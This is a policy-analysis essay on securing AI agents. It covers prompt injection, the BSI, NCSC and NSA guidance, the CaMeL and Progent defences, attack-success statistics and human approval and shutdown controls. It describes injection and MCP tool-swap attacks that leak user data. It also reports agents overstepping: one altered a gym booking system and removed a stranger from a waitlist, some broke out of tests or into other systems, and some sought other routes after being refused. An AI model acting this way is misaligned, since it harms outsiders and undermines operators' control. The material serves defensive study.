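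According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". Germany's BSI was more pessimistic from the start. In July 2023 it warned that indirect prompt injection was an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

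David C now argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values differently, so developers can enforce a separation that already exists. An LLM only predicts the next token. Developers can scan documents for attacks, mark them as data or train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, but these methods all impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

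He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. An LLM can't make that check reliably, because the attacker's words and the user's words reach it in the same form.

This argument shows that current LLMs offer no guarantee against prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A model with a different internal design might one day keep instructions and data apart, and David C's wording ("may never") allows for that possibility.

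Narisetty and colleagues keep the comparison with SQL injection but give much the same advice. They group prompt injection with older flaws such as buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites the part of memory that controls a program. Engineers brought those flaws under control by changing the structure of systems rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. Since nobody can yet build such a structure into an LLM, Narisetty and colleagues want it in the software around the model. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers who hear the comparison will build limits around the model, as they should, or wait for a patch to the model itself.

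David C bases his advice on the assumption that the weakness is permanent. He says designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and should restrict those tools with conventional, rule-based code. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways, and of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. He recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the logs may show their early failures. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may be a poor use for an LLM.

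He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, the developer who named the attack in 2022, and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is sound but very strict. The office assistant that arranges a meeting has to read the suppliers' replies before it books a room, and no supplier has the right to book rooms in the firm. Under a literal reading of the rule, the assistant couldn't book a room after reading those replies. A workable design has to let only the agreed time pass from the email into the booking.

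### The BSI's countermeasures

The BSI had published its own guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, a month before the NCSC's post. Evasion attacks are inputs that get round a model's safeguards while it is running. They include prompt injection and also jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The guide is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a ready-made model. The BSI says the measures "can make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage" (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*), but warns that there is "no single bullet proof solution" (quoted in The Decoder, *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*).

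According to Hussain's *BSI*, a summary on a vendor's blog, the guide sorts its measures into four levels. At the model level, filters check text before and after processing, and structured prompts use special markers to separate the developer's instructions from data. The second level consists of sandboxes and minimal permissions, the third of design patterns that keep the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools, and the fourth of management procedures. As a baseline, the BSI suggests limiting the actions that the model can trigger, labelling what it generates and showing the basis for its decisions, and using structured prompts.

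The BSI compiled these measures from public sources and checked that existing tools or software libraries offer them, according to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from Deutscher Präventionstag, Germany's crime prevention congress. That makes the guide easier to use right away than much of *Careful adoption*.

The BSI's catalogue lists filters and prompt wording as regular measures, whereas David C treats them as extras once the design has limited the consequences of an attack. Paganini says the BSI's measures increase the effort an attack requires. How much that helps depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same hidden line to thousands of recruiters will probably move on to easier targets, but an attacker who wants one company's contracts and can practise on his own copy of the agent may accept a few hundred failures.

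*Careful adoption* combines both approaches. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, write that LLM agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". This is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's argument, because according to David C, an LLM can't make that judgement reliably. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. That may catch some attacks, but as Narisetty and colleagues point out, a model that screens for injections is itself vulnerable to injection.

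### Designs that limit an agent after it reads untrusted text

Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary outside the model. Willison described one of the simplest patterns, which uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, has no tools and returns only a value.

In the booking example, the privileged model fixes the steps in advance: fetch the three replies, get the free hours from each, find one in common and book the room. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns "Thursday, 2 p.m.", which conventional code copies into the booking. A hidden instruction to forward the firm's contracts has no effect, because no step in the plan forwards anything. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false time, but that is a much smaller problem than leaked contracts.

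The pattern doesn't work when the plan depends on what the text contains. If the worker tells the agent to "deal with whatever the supplier needs", nobody can decide the steps until the agent has read the email.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, labels each value with its source and who may see it. A conventional program carries out the agent's plan and checks the labels before every tool call. It could, for example, let a date from an email go into a calendar but refuse to send a contract to an address from the same email.

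Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection of the kinds it covers. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also found side channels, which are ways information can leak without a forbidden tool call.

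Progent, another design, places a checker between an existing agent and its tools. An LLM writes rules about which tools and inputs are allowed for the task, and conventional code enforces them. In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. It is probably more realistic than CaMeL for a firm that already uses agents, because a developer can add it without changing the agent's internals, while CaMeL requires a rebuild.

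Some practitioners agree. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon Web Services and SANS, a security training organisation, regard the instructions in an agent's prompt as mere suggestions. They see the real control as default-deny, which refuses every action not expressly allowed.

### How often attacks succeed

The AgentDojo figures come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote before the defence existed. A real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences, most of which had originally let through almost no attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. All twelve used filters, special prompts or extra model training, and none restricted the agent's actions with fixed rules.

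*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final answer that didn't reveal it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

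The attackers had advantages they would rarely have in practice. They saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. But the rates are averages over experts and beginners, so a skilled attacker would do better than 3%.

A low rate per attempt is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be:

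1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, repeated attempts helped attackers, but less than this formula predicts. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Based on the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The difference is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

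The newest figures come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attackers had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that logs a blood pressure reading when the user had asked for a tutoring session. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the results were as follows.

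| Model under attack | Scenarios that withstood 150 attempts | Scenarios that withstood all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition still worked on recent Gemini models, and weaker Gemini models had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. But when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will hold up once attackers have a better model of their own. The results for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, matter to firms that choose such models for their low cost.

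Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' safety filters and the injection defences outside the model, so these percentages don't describe finished products. The researchers also chose goals that weren't openly malicious, to test whether a model sticks to its instructions rather than whether it recognises harm. A model might well refuse more often if the hidden text told it to empty a bank account. In a separate comparison, with Google's external defences switched on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts.

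There is less evidence on designs that restrict an agent's actions, but it is more encouraging. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. An adaptive attack got past all of them except Progent. Narisetty and colleagues tried Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote to get round Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one attack template and a weak model, and they present the result as a single small data point. Neither study used an attacker comparable to Google DeepMind's 16 agents.

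These results support David C's argument. Training has made the best models much harder to fool, but attackers can still get through. His advice on monitoring also makes sense, since hundreds of failed attempts should show up in the logs. But monitoring won't help if the attacker tests attacks on his own copy of the system and sends the victim only the one that works.

### The NSA's sheet on the Model Context Protocol

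An agent needs some way to reach its tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the usual one. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet of 20 May, sets out what organisations should worry about when they adopt it. The NSA uses a travel assistant to explain how a request passes from user to tool:

1. The user asks an app to plan a trip, and the app passes the request to the LLM.
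2. The LLM interprets it and writes a structured request, such as a search for flights on a certain date.
3. The MCP client, a software library that manages the connection, turns this into a protocol message and sends it.
4. An MCP server matches the message to one of the tools registered with it and calls that tool.
5. The tool does the work, and its result travels back along the same route to the app.

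The result a server returns can enter the model's input, so every server is a possible source of injected text. Tool descriptions are another source, because the model reads them when it chooses a tool.

The NSA's main complaint is that MCP leaves security to whoever implements it. The agency quotes an admission in MCP's own documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". It lists eight groups of weaknesses, and four of them matter most for agents:

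- **Authorisation is optional.** Many servers never check who is calling. Those that do often fail to distinguish a caller who may read a record from one who may delete it, and the protocol gives client and server no way to exchange such permissions when they connect.
- **Tokens need not expire.** MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The core specification recommends good practice but has no binding rules on expiry, renewal or cancellation, so a thief may be able to use a stolen token for a long time.
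- **Tools can change silently.** A user approves a server once. Its operator can later change what the server does or which data it reaches, often without a new request for approval.
- **Logs are thin.** Many implementations keep no logs or record only basic operating data, which leaves investigators unable to trace an action back to its source.

Researchers exploited several of these weaknesses together in a demonstration with WhatsApp. They connected one client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server gave a harmless description of its tool at installation, then replaced it with a harmful one after the second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user.

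The NSA says organisations can apply most of its remedies with standard software such as proxies, firewalls and sandboxes. What an organisation can do alone depends largely on whether it controls both ends of the connection. The last two rows of the table cover weaknesses for which the NSA gives no separate remedy.

| Remedy | What an adopter can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Trust zones | Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, and let traffic out only to approved destinations | Nothing, although MCP itself provides no isolation |
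| Parameter checks | Test every call for expected fields, ranges, sizes and context | Nothing, if the adopter runs the server or a gateway in front of it |
| Sandboxed tools | Confine local tools to the files and networks they need | The operator of a remote server has to sandbox its own tools |
| Signed, expiring messages | Add signatures and expiry times where it runs both client and server | Connections to outsiders need a shared extension to the protocol |
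| Output filtering | Inspect each tool's output before the next step uses it | Nothing, but filters will miss some attacks |
| Logging | Record calls, parameters and identities on its own side | A remote operator has to log what happens inside its server |
| Network scans | Search for unknown, outdated or unprotected MCP servers | Nothing |
| Token lifetimes | Issue short-lived tokens for its own servers | A protocol rule would have to bind everyone else |
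| Fresh approval after a change | Compare tool descriptions with the approved version at each connection | Reliable notice of other changes needs a protocol rule |

Signed messages would not have stopped the attack in the WhatsApp case, because the malicious server could have validly signed its own messages. Output filtering might have caught the new description if the filter covered descriptions as well as results. Comparing the new description with the approved one would have revealed the switch, but a server's operator can also change the code without changing the description. Trust zones offer the best protection here, since they would keep an unvetted server away from any client that can reach private messages.

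Trust zones need precise rules, as a case involving the software platform GitHub shows. Users of the GitHub MCP server granted it blanket access to their private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository. A rule that allows traffic to GitHub would not stop the leak, because both repositories are on GitHub. The NSA recommends rules for specific resources and access methods. Here, the adopter would have to name the repositories the agent may write to.

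Organizations that adopt MCP can therefore do a lot without waiting for a new version, especially if they run their own servers. They have much less control over servers that other companies run. The NSA worked from the November 2025 specification, so later versions may close some of the gaps.

### Whether agent security is ordinary cyber security

*Careful adoption* places AI security within existing cyber security frameworks. Less than three weeks after it came out, the NSA, which co-wrote it, said in the press release for the MCP sheet that established strategies "do not adequately address" the new risks of agents, although authentication, authorisation and input validation remain necessary (NSA, 2026). These positions appear to conflict, but the NSA presumably considered them compatible, since it refers readers of the sheet to *Careful adoption*.

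The two statements are compatible if they are about different things. *Careful adoption* is mainly about who is responsible for an agent and which existing processes should cover it, while the NSA's warning is about whether the methods within those processes are good enough. A security team can be the right one to handle a problem even if it doesn't yet know how to solve it, and *Careful adoption* itself acknowledges gaps in tools and standards.

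Still, the NSA's evidence supports treating these as ordinary security problems more than its warning suggests. The NSA names three new risks: agents that call new tools while running, agents that trust one another's output, and context that leaks from one task into another. Unchecked trust between components is an old problem, and the zero trust design that the BSI and ANSSI recommend is meant to deal with it. Missing authentication, long-lived tokens and poor logs are even older problems. Of its eight groups of weaknesses, the NSA describes only inconsistent behaviour as often outside traditional practice. For example, an agent may read the same request differently depending on earlier context. Nearly all of the NSA's remedies are also conventional.

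Prompt injection is the best argument for the NSA's side. Security teams normally fix a software flaw by installing a patch from the supplier, but if David C is right, no patch will completely fix prompt injection. Teams already face a similar problem with staff who fall for phishing emails. To reduce the harm, they limit what each account can do, require a second approval for large payments and watch for odd behaviour, which is close to what the agencies recommend for agents.

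The comparison with phishing has limits, though. Thousands of agents may run the same model, so a trick that works on one may work on many others, whereas a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. An attacker can also test a message hundreds of times on a private copy of an agent, which isn't possible with an employee.

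Both agencies' positions can therefore be right, but the existing framework needs a different test for approval. A team reviewing an ordinary program asks whether any serious known flaws remain. If the program is an agent that reads text from outsiders, the team should instead assume that the agent will obey an attacker at some point, and decide whether the organisation could accept the result.

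## How much an agent may do without a person

An organisation that expects to lose control of its agent at some point has to decide which tasks to give it. The strictest rule on this in *Careful adoption* is one sentence in the introduction, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because dropping or simplifying a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

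### The reasoning behind the low-risk rule

The agencies never lay out their reasoning step by step, but the introduction, the advice on evaluation and the conclusion together amount to this argument:

1. Methods for testing agents are immature.
2. Agents may behave in ways that their operators did not expect.
3. Some of the resulting harm is irreversible.
4. Organisations should therefore start with tasks where a mistake would do little damage.

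The agencies support the first premise by noting that evaluation results can shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They call reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Even a perfectly realistic test would need many actions to show that harmful ones are rare. If an agent takes 300 independent actions and none is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of actions). At 400 actions a day, a 1% rate would mean four harmful actions daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without a harmful one.

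The premise is weaker for agents with narrow access. If an agent can only read public web pages and save summaries in one folder, its operator can work out the worst possible outcome from that access, whatever the model does.

A small Australian case supports the second premise. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period, and also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got the booking but had not explicitly approved this way of getting it. Most employees would know without being told that they can't remove a stranger from a waiting list, although they sometimes surprise their employers too.

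The assistant could not put the customer back on the list, but the gym's staff presumably could, so whether an action is reversible depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. Other harms, such as a leaked contract, are irreversible for everyone. Operators can make many actions easier to undo, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days, holding payments until the next morning or saving emails as drafts. The third premise is therefore a better argument for restricting particular actions than for ruling out whole tasks.

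These premises support starting with low-risk tasks, but limiting agents to only those tasks is a stronger demand. In their own conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice on 24 July, after an OpenAI test in which models broke out of their testing environment. It advised starting with lower-risk uses and extending autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The rule therefore makes most sense as a temporary limit.

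The agencies are less clear about when to expand an agent's scope. They say operators should base the decision on continuous evaluation, although their first premise is that evaluation is unreliable. A better basis would be evidence that the limits around the agent would contain a failure, because an operator can test a network block or a payment cap much more thoroughly than a model's judgement.

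### Human control points

The agencies want people to be able to approve an agent's actions beforehand, watch live and interrupt during a task, and afterwards audit what happened and reverse it where possible. They give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need approval. They also want the system to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

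The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Suppose an agent is freeing up disk space and wrongly concludes that a folder of old backups is junk. If the agent decides when to ask, the same mistake that makes the deletion dangerous also stops it from asking for approval. An attacker could exploit this arrangement too, by hiding an instruction which states that the manager has already agreed.

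A rule in conventional code avoids both problems because it can hold every deletion in the backup folder for approval, whatever reason the agent gives. The approval screen should also show the actual command and its effect, since an agent that has misunderstood the folder will describe it wrongly to the reviewer.

The agencies also want an agent to stop and refer a question to a person when it is uncertain, which relies partly on the agent's judgement. The two recommendations are consistent if the agent can request extra approvals but can never waive a required one.

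### The NCSC's interim advice

The UK's NCSC published more detailed advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls. The NCSC distinguishes three arrangements, which the office assistant from earlier can illustrate.

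| Arrangement | What the person does | Office assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves actions before they occur | The worker approves each email before it goes out | Slow, and the worker's attention may fade |
| Human on the loop | Monitors the agent and can intervene | The assistant sends emails while the worker watches a live list | An action may be complete before the worker reacts |
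| Human out of the loop | Does not review the work | The assistant files newsletters overnight | Mistakes continue until somebody notices their effects |

One agent can work under all three, depending on the action. The assistant might file newsletters alone, move internal meetings under supervision and write to suppliers only with approval.

The NCSC wants controls to become stricter as agents become more autonomous, because a malfunction can then do more damage. For higher-risk uses it recommends human oversight, technically enforced limits, real-time monitoring and a named person or group responsible for the agent. It warns against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model, because attackers may bypass them. Where an organisation could not tolerate a failure, the NCSC suggests adding safeguards such as classifiers, which sort requests or outputs into allowed and forbidden, and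 deterministic provers, which apply fixed logical rules.

Organisations should also write down what lies inside and outside an agent's scope, including "red lines" it must not cross. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task the planning software may compress earlier parts of the session and could lose an instruction such as "never contact customers". The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but advises against relying on prompts alone.

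Its advice on sandboxes is unusually specific. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists four levels of network restriction:

1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its AI model.
4. It has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Heaton argues that the second level matters even for an agent that can only read, because an approved list blocks most of the ways it could leak data through web addresses. A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation, where the agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. The NCSC advises several layers of isolation because an agent might find and exploit a weakness in one of them.

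Like the Five Eyes guidance, the advice on access is to give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and minimal permissions. The NCSC adds that a proxy can insert a credential into a request so the agent never sees it. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent has contacted them, for example by looking up its IP address. This would help a small website find out whom to call when an unfamiliar agent starts changing its bookings.

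Trials should run during office hours at first, when more people are available to watch. Agents can work overnight and on weekends once the controls have proved effective.

### Emergency shutdown

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. This may take more than stopping the agent's own process. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the model. The planning software has no next step to carry out once it loses the model, and a command that is already running can do much less damage outside the sandbox without network access.

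Some of an agent's effects will continue even after an operator stops it. A payment it has scheduled at the bank will still go out, and a sub-agent on another company's servers may keep running. The operator therefore also needs to cancel the agent's credentials, find its sub-agents and check for unfinished work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point. Operators also need to practise shutdowns, because the person on duty may have only minutes to decide whether to stop a system that the business depends on.

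*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC plans to replace the August advice with formal guidance. That guidance had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, so the interim advice still stands.

### The arithmetic of approval

Human approval takes time. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes

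That is three hours and twenty minutes of continuous checking. If the reviewer looks only at the riskiest 5%, the load is much smaller:

20 × 30 seconds = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

With ten such agents, full review would take more than 33 hours a day, while selective review would take 100 minutes. Reviewers could also use some of the time saved to examine risky actions more closely. Spending five minutes on each of one agent's 20 riskiest actions would take 100 minutes, half the time needed for a quick look at all of its actions.

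Selective review works only if the sorting rule sends the dangerous actions to a person. The share of harmful actions that review catches is the share sent to a person multiplied by the share of those that the person recognises. Full review sends every harmful action to a person, but a tired reviewer may recognise only 40% of them, so it catches 40%. If the sorting rule selects 80% of the harmful actions and a fresh reviewer recognises 90% of those, selective review catches 72%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how checking fewer actions can catch more of the harmful ones when reviewers have limited attention.

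The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A rule that scores each action separately may miss a dangerous sequence, such as the change of bank details followed by a payment in the procurement example. The classification should therefore also depend on what the agent has already done. Reviewing a random sample of the actions classified as safe would show whether the classification works.

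### How people approve actions in practice

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and the source of the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier. Many of its users stop seeing prompts because they turn on full automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting about 20% of the time, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions.

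Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual change as "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Participants said they became less careful as they got used to the agent. They approved prompts they recognised without much thought, and in a hurry they sometimes didn't check at all. Both explanations are probably true of some users, and an approval rate can't distinguish between them.

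Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. In the NCSC's terms, they move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This kind of oversight suits a coding task that goes wrong slowly, but it is a poor defence against a single command that deletes a folder in less than a second.

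*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the sample includes only reports of harm, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

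Better prompts would help with the second problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could recover from an action, so that deleting a file with a backup looks different from deleting the only copy. Even clear prompts have limits, because people pay less attention to warnings the more often they see them, according to earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* also reports that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. A refusal may therefore not be enough, and the operator has to block the forbidden result itself, not just one command that produces it.

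There is some evidence that people do catch problems. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the UK accountants' institute ICAEW, reports on an incident study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage. Taken together, the evidence favours requiring approval for a small number of important actions, because prompting for every action mostly records that somebody clicked "yes".

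### What counts as low risk

The most obvious objection to the low-risk rule is that the agencies never define "low risk". For example, an assistant that books meetings by email can usually also read the contracts, personal details and password resets in the mailbox. The rule excludes most useful email assistants if everything the agent can read must be "non-sensitive", but it excludes very little if only the immediate task must be.

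Some vagueness is unavoidable because organisations differ in what they can tolerate. A day without bookings might be a nuisance for a consultancy and an emergency for a hospital. The agencies' criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility give a security team a starting point. But the agencies set no thresholds, so a firm that badly wants to use an agent can usually justify calling the task low risk.

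The gym case, in which an assistant's access let it harm a stranger during a trivial task, suggests a stricter reading of "low risk". An organisation could classify a task as low risk only if it could absorb and undo the worst result the agent's access permits, including harm to outsiders. An email assistant that can read one calendar and prepare drafts might pass this test, but one that can send messages from any mailbox would not. The agencies don't adopt this test, but it fits their view that an agent's privileges determine its risk.

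### Agents already in critical infrastructure

*Careful adoption* opens by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Three paragraphs later, however, the agencies restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

This objection is partly answered by the fact that critical sectors include plenty of ordinary work. An agent at a power company might sort invoices and have no connection to the grid. But that answer doesn't cover an agent that supports a mission-critical capability, and the agencies offer no exemption or timetable for such systems.

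Much of the guidance makes sense only if some organisations will go beyond the rule and give agents more than low-risk work. An agent that does only low-risk work doesn't need several agents and a person to approve a high-stakes action. The detailed controls probably serve as fallback advice for organisations that have already gone further. It would have been clearer to say so, and to tell those organisations which systems to scale back first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC did set a minimum condition in May, which is that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Containment is the most practical of these tests, because the agencies describe agents' decisions as opaque.

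### Defence at machine speed

Cyber defenders have the best case for an exception. If an attacker's agents can move through a network in minutes, a defender who waits for a person to approve each countermeasure may lose. The NCSC itself has used this argument. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that in July the agency announced Cyber Shield, a plan to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. Computer Weekly adds that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with the low-risk rule the NCSC endorsed two months earlier.

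Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more cautious. In the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (21 September 2026), he argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, but a defender's agent often gets no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive step can disrupt the live systems it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

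He proposes judging automation by reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Two common defensive actions come out very differently.

| Factor | Disconnecting one suspicious laptop | Installing a patch on the company's VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | Everyone who works remotely |
| Impact | One person stops work for a while | All remote work stops if the patch fails |
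| Criticality | Usually low | High |
| Predictability | High, because the step is simple | Lower, because the patch may clash with local settings |
| Reversibility | Staff can reconnect it in minutes | Staff may have to travel to the site to undo it |

Speed and human control are easier to reconcile if people make the decision in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), written with the Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber security centres, limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". AI may run prepared response plans at machine speed, but people oversee high-impact decisions and approve destructive or irreversible changes. For example, a security team could authorise an agent to disconnect laptops automatically, and the agent could later do so overnight without waiting for further approval.

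The choice of what to approve in advance comes down to a comparison of losses. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is genuine, *D* the loss from waiting for a person and *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm. Automatic action is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose one alert in five is genuine, and a delay in responding to a genuine alert costs £50,000. Delay then costs an average of £10,000 per alert. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs £200, an average of £160 per alert, so the agent should act. Shutting down the ordering system by mistake costs £500,000, an average of £400,000 per alert, so the agent should call someone. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't influence the alerts. An attacker who knows the rule could plant false evidence to make the defender's agent shut down healthy systems, which is one reason to cap how many machines it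 may disconnect in an hour.

Chismon accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, while improving security by traditional means. But the time available for human judgement is shrinking. On 1 December the NCSC described a "significant step up" in AI's attacking ability and told organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Chismon lists urgent patching among the defensive actions that can go badly wrong. Organisations can patch both quickly and safely only if they decide beforehand which patches may be installed automatically, try them on a few machines first and keep a tested way to remove them.

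## Incidents in which agents exceed their instructions

Until mid-2026 the agencies wrote advice mostly for organisations that use agents, and they worried most about attackers who trick or hijack those agents. That summer, agents at several AI companies broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, so advice to customers could not have prevented them.

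### A wider concern and a new audience

*Careful adoption* had already included a case of harm without an attacker, in which an agent switches off security updates to keep a system running. On 14 May 2026, two weeks after that guidance came out, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report examines both attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

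Earlier guidance covered unprompted misbehaviour as one topic among several. On 16 October, NIST's testing centre CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published separate guidance on it, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for AI companies. The agencies are still concerned about attackers' agents, the older problem, and CISA issued its alert about them six weeks later.

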